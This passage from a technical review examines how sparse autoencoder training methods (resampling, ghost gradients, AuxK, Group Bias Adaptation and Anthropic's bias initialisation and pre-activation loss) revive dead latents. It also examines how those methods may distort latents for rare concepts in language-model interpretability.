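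This is an inference from the formula, and Chaudhry and colleagues don't test it. They argue that their running average won't decay to zero between firings of a rare concept, because it covers tens of millions of tokens. That makes the average accurate, but an accurate average for a rare concept is still low. To prove that the method finds the true concepts, they also assume that each concept's average activation stays above a fixed minimum. They justify this by arguing that a concept must be reasonably strong to affect the model, which overlooks how often the concept occurs.

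On Pythia with an L0 of about 128, the most frequent tenth of latents accounted for 86% of firings with TopK but only 48% with the new method, even though an extra penalty on rare latents should make firings more concentrated. The squared penalty may be responsible, since it is lower when a common concept is spread over several similar latents, each of which then fires. The decoder directions on Pythia fit this explanation, with a 90th percentile of similarity of 0.63 for the new method and 0.33 for TopK, but on Llama the new method made the directions less similar.

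So a flatter distribution of firings doesn't prove that rare concepts have gained their own latents. The synthetic experiments can't show this either, because Chaudhry and colleagues drew 16 of 1,024 concepts at random for each input. Every concept appeared in about 1.6% of inputs, so no concept was rarer than the others.

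## Do resampling and auxiliary losses recover real features?

Centring, whitening and better starting weights help keep latents from dying. Trainers can also revive dead latents. Resampling gives them new weights, while ghost gradients and AuxK add a term to the loss so that they receive a gradient. These methods can sharply reduce the number of dead latents. It is much less clear whether the revived latents represent real concepts, or what happens to latents that are inactive only because their concepts are rare.

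### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each round had six steps:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million tokens.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss, and draw one input for each dead latent.
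4. Scale that input to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder weights, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for all the changed weights.

A resampled latent has small encoder weights, so it fires only weakly at first, which limits its interference with the live latents. The loss still spiked after resampling, and training diverged when resampling was too frequent.

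Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents outside the ultralow-density cluster. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights. Bricken and colleagues call their evidence for such design choices anecdotal because they did not run rigorous ablations.

Squaring the loss favours rare inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, because an input with ten times the loss of another is 100 times as likely to be drawn. But an input can be drawn only if it is in the sample. If occurrences are independent, a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ has a 56% chance of appearing among 819,200 inputs, and one with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ has a 0.8% chance. An input also usually contains several concepts, so a resampled latent starts as a mixture of concepts that later training has to separate.

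Training lasted 1 million steps, so resampling stopped after the first tenth. If a latent learned a rare concept after that, resampling could not erase it, however long the latent went without activating.

### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, an auxiliary loss for dead latents, defined as those that have not fired for 2 million tokens. The SAE computes its reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂, then runs a second pass with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU(a) with exp(a), where a is a latent's pre-activation. The method scales the combined output of these latents to half the length of e and measures its squared distance from e. It then rescales this distance to match the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss. No gradient flows through either scale factor.

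The exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so a latent receives a gradient even if its pre-activation is negative on every token. The scaled output is always shorter than the error, so the extra loss tends to push pre-activations up until the latents fire.

Anthropic reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, and often none. They performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute required, but Anthropic thought this could be worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling.

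Later results for ghost gradients were less favourable. In February, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. The method helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. Google DeepMind replicated the method and found that it did worse than resampling.

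The original ghost gradients method scales the combined output of the dead latents to the same length however many are dead, so a single dead latent can receive a gradient that thousands would otherwise share. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of latents that were dead made ghost gradients competitive, but Google DeepMind still saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

By April, Anthropic had stopped using both resampling and auxiliary losses. Neither had lowered the loss, and fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training, where "dead" meant not having fired for 10 million samples. The new recipe started each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions and increased the L1 penalty from zero over the first 5% of training. It also let decoder vectors vary in length and included their length in the penalty. Anthropic thought that resampling "low value"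 latents, whether dead or not, might still help.

Death rates did not stay this low at larger scales. In the largest SAE trained by Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, 65% of latents were dead. Resampling is probably not to blame, because Anthropic had already dropped it from its standard recipe. Anthropic's January remark about very large SAEs is better evidence that resampling works poorly at scale.

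Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) still used ghost gradients to train SAEs on GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues based AuxK on a similar idea but made it simpler and cheaper. They typically flag a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. For each token, AuxK takes the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them to build ê, a reconstruction of the error e. The full loss is

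‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is typically 1/32. The encoder has already computed the pre-activations of all latents, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the computing cost.

Gao and colleagues report up to 90% dead latents without any remedy and 7% in their largest SAE, but these figures come from different models. The 90% is from an ablation with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, and the 7% is from an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, or about 1.1 million dead latents. They attribute most of the reduction to combining AuxK with matching encoder and decoder directions at the start of training.

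Gao and colleagues' experiments do not show that AuxK beats resampling. They trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and resampled dead latents four times per run. Their ReLU and other baselines generally had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. AuxK avoids the sudden replacement of weights, but they did not compare the two methods on otherwise identical SAEs.

AuxK has since become common. *Explanations that Transfer* compares results with and without it on medical search, in a fairly clean test. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used AuxK in eight training runs and recorded almost no dead latents at its checkpoints. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of a language model's layers from the layers' inputs. A latent at one layer can contribute to the predictions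 for all later layers.

| Work | Latents | A latent counts as dead if silent for | Dead with AuxK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 10 million tokens | 7% |
| *Explanations that Transfer*, k = 64 | 9,216 | the training corpus and queries | 0.4% (29% without AuxK) |
| *Explanations that Transfer*, k = 128 | 9,216 | the training corpus and queries | 2.0% (14% without AuxK) |
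| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 | 10 million activations | at most 0.02% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 per layer | 8.2 million tokens | 3.0% to 3.2% |

Zhuo and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU version, in which 41.2% of latents were dead. It used a different sparsity step as well as a different auxiliary loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AuxK. AuxK is also less effective on activations with a large constant shift, and it left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst cases that Simon and colleagues studied.

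### How the window affects rare latents

Resampling and auxiliary losses target only silent latents, but they can indirectly reduce how often common latents fire, because revived latents take a share of the fixed budget of firings. In a TopK SAE with 2 million latents and k = 32, the live latents fire on an average of 0.016% of tokens if 90% of the dictionary is dead, and 0.0016% if none of it is. The death rates above do not show which latents lose those firings. An auxiliary loss can also change the shared bias b, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* notes that this can affect every latent's pre-activation.

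The window affects rare latents more directly. A working latent that fires less than about once per window is often counted as dead, so the window sets a soft lower limit on firing frequency. The table gives the frequency that corresponds to one firing per window and, assuming independent firings, the chance that a latent with a given frequency counts as dead at any moment.

| Method | Window (tokens) | One firing per window | Counts as dead at 10⁻⁷ | Counts as dead at 10⁻⁸ |
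| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost gradients | 2 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 82% | 98% |
| AuxK (Zhuo and colleagues) | 8.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 44% | 92% |
| AuxK (Gao and colleagues) | 10 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 37% | 90% |
| Resampling | 102 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.004% | 36% |

Some windows are set in training steps instead of tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies an auxiliary loss once a unit has not fired for 100 steps on GPT-2 or 1,000 steps on Mistral. The floor then also depends on the batch size.

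Suppose a latent in the 16-million-latent SAE has correctly learned a concept that occurs on one token in 100 million. With batches of 131,072 tokens, which Gao and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the concept appears about once every 760 steps, and AuxK treats the latent as dead for about 690 of those steps. If 1.1 million latents are dead and AuxK selects them equally often, it uses this latent on about 41,000 unrelated tokens for every token that contains the concept.

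On each of those tokens, the auxiliary loss pulls the latent's decoder direction towards the part of the error that the selected dead latents have not yet reconstructed. It also changes the encoder weights so that the latent responds more to tokens where its decoder direction would reduce that error. Neither change has to be related to the rare concept. If the latent changes enough to fire on something more common, AuxK stops counting it as dead, and the number of dead latents falls even though the SAE has lost a correct latent.

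AuxK's small weight of 1/32 may offer little protection, because Gao and colleagues configured Adam so that its updates don't depend on the overall scale of the loss. When a latent's recent gradients all come from AuxK, multiplying them by 1/32 hardly changes how far its weights move.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is within the range they tried for their ReLU SAEs, a weight could move by about 0.07 in 690 steps if its gradient never changed sign. A typical entry in a 768-dimensional unit-length decoder direction is only 0.036. Real gradients often change sign, so the weights would move less, but the direction could still change substantially before the concept appears again.

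This is a deduction from how the methods work, and the damage could be smaller. The ReLU that prevents AuxK from reviving some dead latents would also protect a correct rare latent if its pre-activation is negative on every token without its concept. Ghost gradients lack this protection because their exponential is never exactly zero, although its slope is tiny for very negative pre-activations.

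Most SAEs also train on too little data for the floor to be the main obstacle. Zhuo and colleagues trained on 3.2 billion tokens, in which a concept that appears once per 100 million tokens would occur about 32 times. That may be too few for an SAE to learn the concept well enough for AuxK to do any harm.

The floor matters more for very large dictionaries, which should be able to represent rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a cutoff of roughly one divided by the number of live latents. If that also held for the GPT-4 SAE, which has about 15 million live latents, the cutoff would be near 7 × 10⁻⁸. AuxK would treat a correct latent at that frequency as dead about half the time. Lengthening the window from 10 million to 30 million tokens would reduce this to about 13%, but AuxK would take longer to start training latents that really were dead.

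### What dead latents learn from the error

An auxiliary loss could also help rare concepts, because the error contains whatever the live latents have missed. The benefit depends on how the method weights tokens. Suppose one concept is 100 times rarer than another, but its tokens have ten times the reconstruction loss. Resampling is equally likely to start a latent from either concept if both are in the sample, because squaring the loss cancels the difference in frequency. With the AuxK formula above, the rarer concept's tokens contribute a tenth as much as the other concept's tokens to the error that dead latents try to reconstruct.

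Gao and colleagues, however, normalise the auxiliary loss for each token because the scale of the error changes during training. If this means dividing by the size of that token's error, a badly reconstructed token counts no more than a well reconstructed one. The rarer concept's tokens would then have only a hundredth of the influence. AuxK would mainly train dead latents to reconstruct errors that recur on many tokens, which might come from missing concepts, finer parts of common concepts or noise.

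The best test would vary the window and the weight α while tracking latents for known rare concepts. Gao and colleagues say that training is generally not very sensitive to α or to how many dead latents AuxK selects, but this describes training as a whole, and an SAE could lose thousands of its rarest latents with almost no change in reconstruction loss. The studies discussed here use very different windows, but they also differ in model, dictionary size and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the window's effect. A researcher could instead continue training one SAE with several windows and measure how far the decoder directions of its rare latents move. If the argument above is right, the latents should move most when they fire less than once per window.

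Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, try to help rare latents without waiting for them to become inactive. Their method replaces the encoder with a repeated search for the latents that best explain each input, and it rescales decoder updates according to each latent's expected activation frequency. They prove that this gives rare and common latents the same local learning rate. The correction also doesn't train rare latents to reconstruct unrelated errors.

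### Are revived latents as good as the others?

No published study appears to compare an SAE's revived latents with its latents that never died. Existing studies compare whole SAEs, so they can show that a method helped overall but not what the revived latents represent.

Reviving dead latents seems to improve reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues found a lower loss with resampling, and Gao and colleagues found substantially worse reconstruction when many latents were dead. But SAEs with similar numbers of live latents can differ in quality. For example, in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, better starting directions gave a slightly lower reconstruction error than AuxK.

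Some revived latents may be redundant. Anthropic said that its 2023 setup, which included resampling, often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries. Resampling could have contributed to the near-duplicates, because two dead latents reinitialized from similar inputs start with similar directions. Anthropic did not test this, and its later recipe changed too many other things for a comparison to identify the cause.

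An SAE with no dead latents can still have latents that are not useful. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and AuxK on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They report 0.0% dead latents with both a standard encoder and a modified one. They then had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each SAE, and a second model tried to predict from each description when the latent fires. Only about a fifth of the latents passed this test with either encoder.

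The standard SAE also had many latents that responded mainly to the length of the activation vector, which the language model mostly discards before using the vector. Latents with no close counterpart in the modified SAE fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. The modified encoder, which depends mostly on the vector's direction, raised the average accuracy of single-latent classifiers from 67% to 81% with almost the same reconstruction quality. Both SAEs used AuxK, so this difference is not evidence against AuxK, but counting dead latents would not have revealed the problem.

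Rarity alone doesn't seem to make the latents of an AuxK-trained SAE hard to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between firing frequency and interpretability. One of the most interpretable latents, for a raised diaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples and had an F1 score of 0.97. But its frequency of 0.03% is about 3,000 times the AuxK floor of 10⁻⁷, and a latent at the floor would probably not fire at all in 500,000 samples.

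Death rates also don't reliably predict usefulness in later analysis. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much of a language model's computation on 100 prompts they could trace through latents rather than unexplained error. Their JumpReLU transcoder scored 0.589 with 41% of its latents dead. A TopK version with a fixed number of active latents per layer scored 0.577 with 3% dead. The JumpReLU version probably scored higher because it used 452 latents per token, compared with 360 for the TopK version. Their new method, which lets the number of active latents vary between layers, scored highest at 0.617, also with about 3% dead.

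It is not known whether revived latents are as stable across random seeds as other latents. *Explanations that Transfer* shows that the number of dead latents can vary between seeds, but not whether the same concepts gained latents in each run. With AuxK and k = 64, the average over three seeds was 38 dead latents, with a 95% interval of ±116.

The death rate itself is also problematic because Zhuo and colleagues use the same window to choose which latents AuxK trains and to count dead ones. A latent could stop firing, receive an auxiliary gradient, fire briefly and stop again. If it fires at least once per window, it never counts as dead in the final figure, even if it has learned nothing useful. Counting over a much longer window after training, with AuxK turned off, would make such latents easier to find, but telling them apart from latents that correctly fire rarely would still require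 an interpretability test.

Comparing revived latents with those that never died should be fairly easy, since AuxK already requires the trainer to track how long each latent has been silent. The trainer could also record which latents ever crossed the threshold for being counted as dead. Researchers could then compare the two groups' interpretability, stability and effect on the language model. The groups would need similar firing frequencies. Otherwise, any difference might arise because revived latents had less time to learn or represented rarer concepts.

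## What happens when biases are adjusted towards a target firing rate?

Resampling and auxiliary losses act only after a latent has stopped firing. Bias adaptation instead controls how often each latent fires by changing its encoder bias, the entry cᵢ in the earlier formula for pre-activations. Lowering cᵢ makes the latent fire on fewer tokens and raising it makes the latent fire on more, so a trainer who tracks how often a latent fires can steer it towards almost any frequency. Choosing that frequency is harder. Early methods gave every unit the same target, and a recent method for SAEs gives different targets to different groups of latents.

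### The same target for every unit

In competitive learning, N units each store a point. For each input, the unit whose point is closest wins and its point moves towards the input, so a unit whose point starts far from the data may never win. *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (DeSieno, 1988) solved this with a bias that depends on how often each unit wins. If a unit wins a fraction pᵢ of the time, the method subtracts C(1/N − pᵢ) from its squared distance to the input, where C is a constant. This makes a unit more likely to win if it has been winning less than 1/N of the time, and less likely if it has been winning more.

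DeSieno tested this with 15 units that all started at 0.5. Each input was the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so most inputs were close to 0. With the conscience, the units won about equally often after 3,200 inputs. Without it, they were still badly distributed after 32,000, and in some other runs several units never won.

If all units are used equally often, most of them end up where inputs are common. With 15 equally likely regions in this example, the one nearest 0 is 0.012 wide and the one nearest 1 is 0.34 wide. For concepts, this would mean many narrow latents for common material and a few broad ones for everything rare.

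*Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (Földiák, 1990) uses adaptive thresholds in a network where several units can fire at once. A unit's threshold rises by γ(1 − p) when it fires and falls by γp when it doesn't, so it stops drifting only when the unit fires on a fraction p of inputs, a target shared by all units. Units that fire together also learn to inhibit each other, which makes their activity less correlated.

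If every unit must fire on a tenth of the inputs, a pattern present in half of them cannot have its own unit. The network has to represent that pattern some other way. *Cumulative inhibition in neural networks* notes that in Földiák's scheme, frequent patterns get fewer units than infrequent ones.

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) enforces exactly equal use of units in networks trained on images. Its "lifetime sparsity" keeps only the largest k% of each unit's activations in a batch and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier table of tokens and latents, this would fix the number of ones in each column, whereas TopK fixes the number in each row. Every unit gets an update from every batch, so none can die.

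Adjusting biases towards a target firing rate, k, makes a unit fire even when its concept is absent. If k is 5%, a unit for a concept found in one image per 1,000 would still fire on 50 in every 1,000, so at least 98% of its firings would be mistakes. Lowering k produced units that fired less often and improved classification, but when k was too low, the units became too specific and no longer divided images into parts.

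### What equal rates optimise

The main theoretical argument for equal use comes from information theory. If a latent fires with frequency p, its on/off state has an entropy of

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Because h(p) is concave, moving two unequal frequencies closer together while keeping their sum the same raises the total entropy. For a fixed L0, the total is highest when all latents fire equally often. The pattern of active latents can carry at most this total entropy as information, and it reaches that limit only if the latents fire independently. Földiák's thresholds push units towards firing equally often, and the inhibition between units reduces their dependence on each other.

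In the earlier example with 32,768 latents and k = 32, the total is 366 bits per token with equal frequencies and 269 with the shifted Zipf distribution.

However, this argument is about how much information the code can carry, not whether each latent matches a concept. If concepts occur independently with the shifted Zipf frequencies, their presence or absence carries only 269 bits per token. A code that carries 366 bits must also record something else, such as finer distinctions within common concepts. Well-compressed computer files are an extreme case, where zeros and ones are about equally common but individual bits aren't expected to mean anything.

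The evidence from vision research mostly concerns coding efficiency. *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2019) trained 676 filters on small image patches. Training with a rule that evened out how often the algorithm chose each filter gave a lower final coding cost, in bits, than training without it. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) proves that a descendant of Földiák's network learns approximately the best linear model of its inputs, given constraints on average firing rates. The proof assumes the target rates and doesn't establish that they are the right ones.

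### Neuron resonance

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a latent should fire as often as its concept occurs. They ask whether, conversely, making a latent fire at a certain rate leads it to learn a concept that occurs at about that rate.

Chen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where each input is the sum of s = 3 concepts drawn at random from n. Every concept therefore has the same frequency, f = s/n. The concepts have random directions in d dimensions. The researchers trained SAEs whose biases kept all latents near a single target rate p, then varied p and d and counted how many concepts had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

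With 128 concepts and 512 latents, the SAEs recovered most concepts over a wide range of rates above f. With 65,536 concepts and about 262,000 latents, the range was much narrower and shrank as d fell. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "neuron resonance", by analogy with tuning a radio. Their theory predicts that a latent with rate p can learn a concept with frequency f if

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, df)

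where ≲ ignores logarithmic factors.

The limit df comes from how a latent's direction changes during training. Tokens that contain the concept all push the latent the same way. Pushes from other tokens partly cancel, and they cancel more completely in higher dimensions. In a simplified version of the proof, each step multiplies α, the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the concept's, by roughly df/p when α is small, so the latent moves towards the concept only if p is below df. The √f limit comes from interference by other concepts and applies when s is large. For s = 3, the theorem gives a stricter limit, close to f^(2/3).

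The table applies the formula to d = 1,536, the size of the activations in their main language-model experiments.

| Concept frequency f | √f | df | Highest rate p | Highest p / f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3.2% | over 100% | 3.2% | 32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.32% | 1.5% | 0.32% | 316 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.032% | 0.015% | 0.015% | 1,536 |

The formula allows a latent to fire hundreds of times as often as its concept occurs, which is a looser match than "resonance" suggests. Chen and colleagues expect a narrow band in real models because these have many more concepts than dimensions. But by their definition, the narrow case requires d < √n, which means more than 2.4 million concepts for a model with 1,536 dimensions. A language model may well have that many, but the band would still span a factor of up to d.

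The theorem also concerns a latent's direction, not the tokens on which it fires. If a latent fires on 0.32% of tokens and its concept has a frequency of 10⁻⁵, at most one in 316 of its firings can be correct, even if its direction is perfect. The correct firings would be much stronger than the others, so the latent could still be useful, but its firing frequency would provide almost no information about how common the concept is.

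The guarantee requires that all concepts have similar frequencies and that latents do not influence each other during training. It also requires at least about n/pˢ latents, which for p = 1% and s = 3 means a million per concept. The experiments succeeded with four per concept, so training can work with far fewer latents than the theorem requires, at least on data this simple.

### Group Bias Adaptation

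In real data, concepts have many different frequencies and nobody knows them in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), which covers a wide range of rates at once. It works as follows:

1. Divide the latents into groups, by default ten of equal size. Give each group a target rate that is a fixed fraction of the previous group's.
2. Train the weights on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty and no gradient on the encoder biases.
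3. Over a buffer of tokens, record how often each latent fires and its largest pre-activation, r.
4. If a latent fires more often than its target, lower its bias by 0.01r.
5. If a latent fires on less than a tiny fraction ε of tokens, raise its bias by 0.01 times the average r of the latents in its group that fired.
6. Keep all biases between −1 and 0, empty the buffer and continue.

Mixture-of-experts trainers use similar bias updates to balance the load on experts.

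In one synthetic test, half of the inputs contained 3 concepts and half contained 20, and each of the 128 concepts appeared in about 9% of inputs. GBA recovered every concept when its target firing rates ranged from 50% to 0.1%, but only 4% of them when the highest target was 1%. This fits the theory, in which a latent cannot learn a concept that occurs much more often than the latent may fire. TopK recovered 98% of the concepts with k = 20 but only 24% with k = 30.

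In another test, half of the concepts had a high frequency and half had a low one. GBA with four groups clearly outperformed a single target when the rare concepts were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. This supports using several targets, although the test used only two frequencies, not a long-tailed distribution.

### Results on language models

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same L0, GBA reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty or a single target rate. The exact targets mattered little as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was 50%. Lowering the highest target to 5% made reconstruction worse. The lowest target had only a minor effect, as expected, since rare latents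 contribute little to the average reconstruction error.

GBA also learned slightly more consistent latents than TopK across random seeds. Chen and colleagues counted a latent as consistent if another run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.9.

| Latents compared | Consistent, GBA | Consistent, TopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% by maximum activation | 3.66% | 3.17% |
| Top 25% | 1.46% | 1.27% |
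| Top 50% | 0.73% | 0.63% |
| All | 0.37% | 0.32% |

The percentages fall in proportion to the number of latents compared, so nearly all the consistent latents must be in the top 10%. GBA has about 240 of them and TopK about 210, out of 66,000. GBA's advantage is steady across pairs of runs, but it amounts to only about 30 latents and is not evidence about rare latents that fire weakly. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than both by most measures.

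Chen and colleagues tested GBA on Gemma 2 2B with SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. With an L0 of 309, GBA explained 90% of the variance, compared with 86% for a TopK SAE with an L0 of 334. It also had the lowest absorption score of the seven designs tested, 0.004 compared with 0.027 for TopK. Absorption lets an SAE activate a specific latent without also activating the general one. GBA has no per-token limit on active latents and no sparsity penalty, so it gains less from activating fewer latents, which may explain the low score.

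GBA does nothing specific to prevent other mixtures, however. If a concept *a* always occurs with either *b* or −*b*, an SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly with latents for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in GBA then favors learning a separate latent for *a*.

They also say that GBA keeps 99% of latents alive, meaning that they fire at least once during evaluation. The share of live latents depends heavily on L0. The table gives this share for each SAE, with its L0 in brackets.

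| L0 range | GBA | TopK | JumpReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–200 | 72% (133) | 91% (173) | 72% (163) |
| 300–400 | 97% (309) | 87% (334) | 71% (305) |
| 600–850 | 99.7% (695) | 72% (656) | 58% (605) |

To reach an L0 of 133, Chen and colleagues lowered the smallest target to 0.01%, weakened the upward bias updates and put more latents in the low-frequency groups. Taking these changes further left more than half of the latents dead, which they explain by the difficulty of maintaining such low rates with limited batch sizes. So GBA prevents death most reliably when latents are allowed to fire often. The sparsest SAE also did much worse than TopK on a test of removing spurious correlations (0.107 compared with 0.321), possibly because so many of its latents were in groups with very low targets.

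### How far the targets set the frequencies

A GBA target acts as an upper limit on how often a latent fires. The algorithm lowers the bias of a latent that fires more often than its target, but it doesn't change the bias when the firing frequency is between ε and the target. The project page for *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* describes a stricter rule that raises the bias whenever a latent is below its target. Under that rule the targets would determine almost the whole frequency distribution, but under the published algorithm they determine only part of it.

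With 66,000 latents split into ten groups of 6,600 and target firing rates from 10% to 0.01%, each group's target is 0.46 times the previous one. Multiplying 6,600 by a group's target gives the maximum number of its latents that can be active on an average token.

| Groups | Ceilings | Active latents allowed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 660 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 306 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 142 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 66 |
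| 5 to 7 | 0.46% to 0.10% | 51 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.046% to 0.010% | 5 |
| All | | about 1,230 |

More than half of the allowance belongs to the first group, but actual SAEs use much less than they are allowed. The Gemma SAEs had 20 groups and a highest target of 50%. If the groups were equal, the first had about 3,300 latents and could have averaged 1,650 active latents per token. Since the total L0 was 309, those latents must have fired on less than 10% of tokens on average. The algorithm never lowers the bias of a latent that is below its ceiling, so these lower frequencies must come from the weights, which become more selective during training. The data therefore strongly influence the frequencies at the top of the distribution.

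The rules leave less room at low firing frequencies. An earlier version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) sets ε to 10⁻⁶, but the buffer is too short to measure a frequency that low. In the language-model experiments it holds about 40,000 tokens, so a latent that fires once has a measured frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A latent therefore falls below ε only if it never fires in the buffer. If firings are independent, a latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ is absent from 67% of buffers, and one with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ from 96%.

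A latent's bias goes up each time the latent doesn't fire within the window, and comes down only when the latent exceeds its ceiling. The window is 250 times shorter than the usual one for AuxK, so a correct latent for a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would gradually start firing on other tokens. In the group with a ceiling of 0.01%, the two rules push latents towards a range of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, whatever the frequencies of their concepts.

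This may do little harm in a dictionary of 66,000 latents. Such a dictionary would mostly learn concepts with frequencies above about 1/66,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, by the rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude. A dictionary with millions of latents would need a much longer buffer.

The ceilings also determine how many latents are available for rare concepts. Geometrically spaced ceilings cover a wide range of frequencies with few groups, but if the groups are of equal size, each tenfold range of ceilings has the same number of latents. Chen and colleagues say that this spacing matches the long tail of concept frequencies in language. Under a Zipf distribution with s = 1, however, about 90% of the concepts with frequencies between 10% and 0.01% would be rarer than 0.1%, and only three of the ten groups have ceilings below that. Latents in the other groups can fire less often than their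 ceilings, but nothing pushes them to.

The lowest ceiling is unclear. The 2026 paper gives a default range of 10% to 0.01%, while the 2025 version and the project page give 10% to 0.1%. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives 50% to 0.1% for the main experiments.

| Range of ceilings, ten groups | Active latents allowed per token | Latents with a ceiling below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 0.01% | 1,230 | 30% |
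| 10% to 0.1% | 1,640 | none |
| 50% to 0.1% | 6,610 | none |

With a lowest ceiling of 0.1%, GBA doesn't require any latent to be rare by the standards of most published SAEs.

The measured frequencies don't show whether GBA finds rarer concepts. On Qwen, the most selective latents typically fired on 0.1% to 10% of tokens, more often than most latents discussed so far. Chen and colleagues conclude that GBA captures infrequent concepts better than TopK, whose selective latents had higher activation rates. But they measured these rates as the share of tokens with a non-negative pre-activation. A TopK latent can have a positive pre-activation on many tokens and still rarely be among the k largest, so this measure overstates how often TopK latents fire.

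A few GBA latents fired on more than 10% of tokens despite their ceiling. This was possible because the algorithm never lowers a bias below −1. Chen and colleagues see this as a useful exception for very common concepts.

### Setting the rate only at the start

A training recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 uses a target firing rate only to set the initial biases. Before training, it runs a sample of data through the SAE and chooses each encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the number of latents. In a dictionary of a million latents, each latent starts out firing on 1% of tokens. By the L0 identity, an average token initially activates about 10,000 latents, whatever the dictionary size. A sparsity penalty that grows from zero throughout training then reduces this number.

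All latents start with the same firing frequency, but their frequencies can diverge during training as some learn common concepts and others learn rare ones. Bias initialisation should also prevent the early deaths that Simon and colleagues traced to a large average activation, because each latent's own bias cancels the resulting constant shift. A latent whose pre-activation hardly varies also gets a threshold suited to its range.

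Anthropic thinks this initialisation is important for avoiding dead latents, but it did not test all the choices in the recipe separately and reports no death rates. The recipe includes a second remedy, which continues throughout training.

### Raising the pre-activations of silent latents

Anthropic's pre-activation loss penalises latents for being below their firing threshold. For latent i, with pre-activation aᵢ, threshold θᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the loss on each token is

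λ_P · ReLU(θᵢ − aᵢ) · ‖dᵢ‖

(The published formula uses the latent's output instead of the pre-activation aᵢ, but the loss's name and description fit the pre-activation.) Unlike AuxK, this loss gives a latent a gradient even if its pre-activation is negative on every token. Anthropic found the loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

This loss has no window, because it acts on each latent on every token where that latent is silent. It therefore pushes a correct latent for a rare concept upward almost all the time. The small coefficient λ_P protects the latent, at 3 × 10⁻⁶ compared with about 20 for the sparsity penalty. The sparsity penalty acts only when the latent fires, so its average effect is proportional to the firing frequency. Judging by these coefficients alone, the two forces balance at a frequency of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, close to the soft floor that AuxK creates with a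 window of 10 million tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because the real balance also depends on the slopes of the two penalties and on the reconstruction loss.

Averaged over many tokens, the gradient of the pre-activation loss moves a silent latent's encoder weights towards the mean activation vector. Anthropic's encoder doesn't subtract that mean, so silent latents should all drift in a similar direction, the reverse of the drift that produced the ultralow-density cluster. The reconstruction loss can give a latent its own direction only after the latent begins to fire. AuxK, by contrast, directs silent latents towards what the SAE reconstructs badly.

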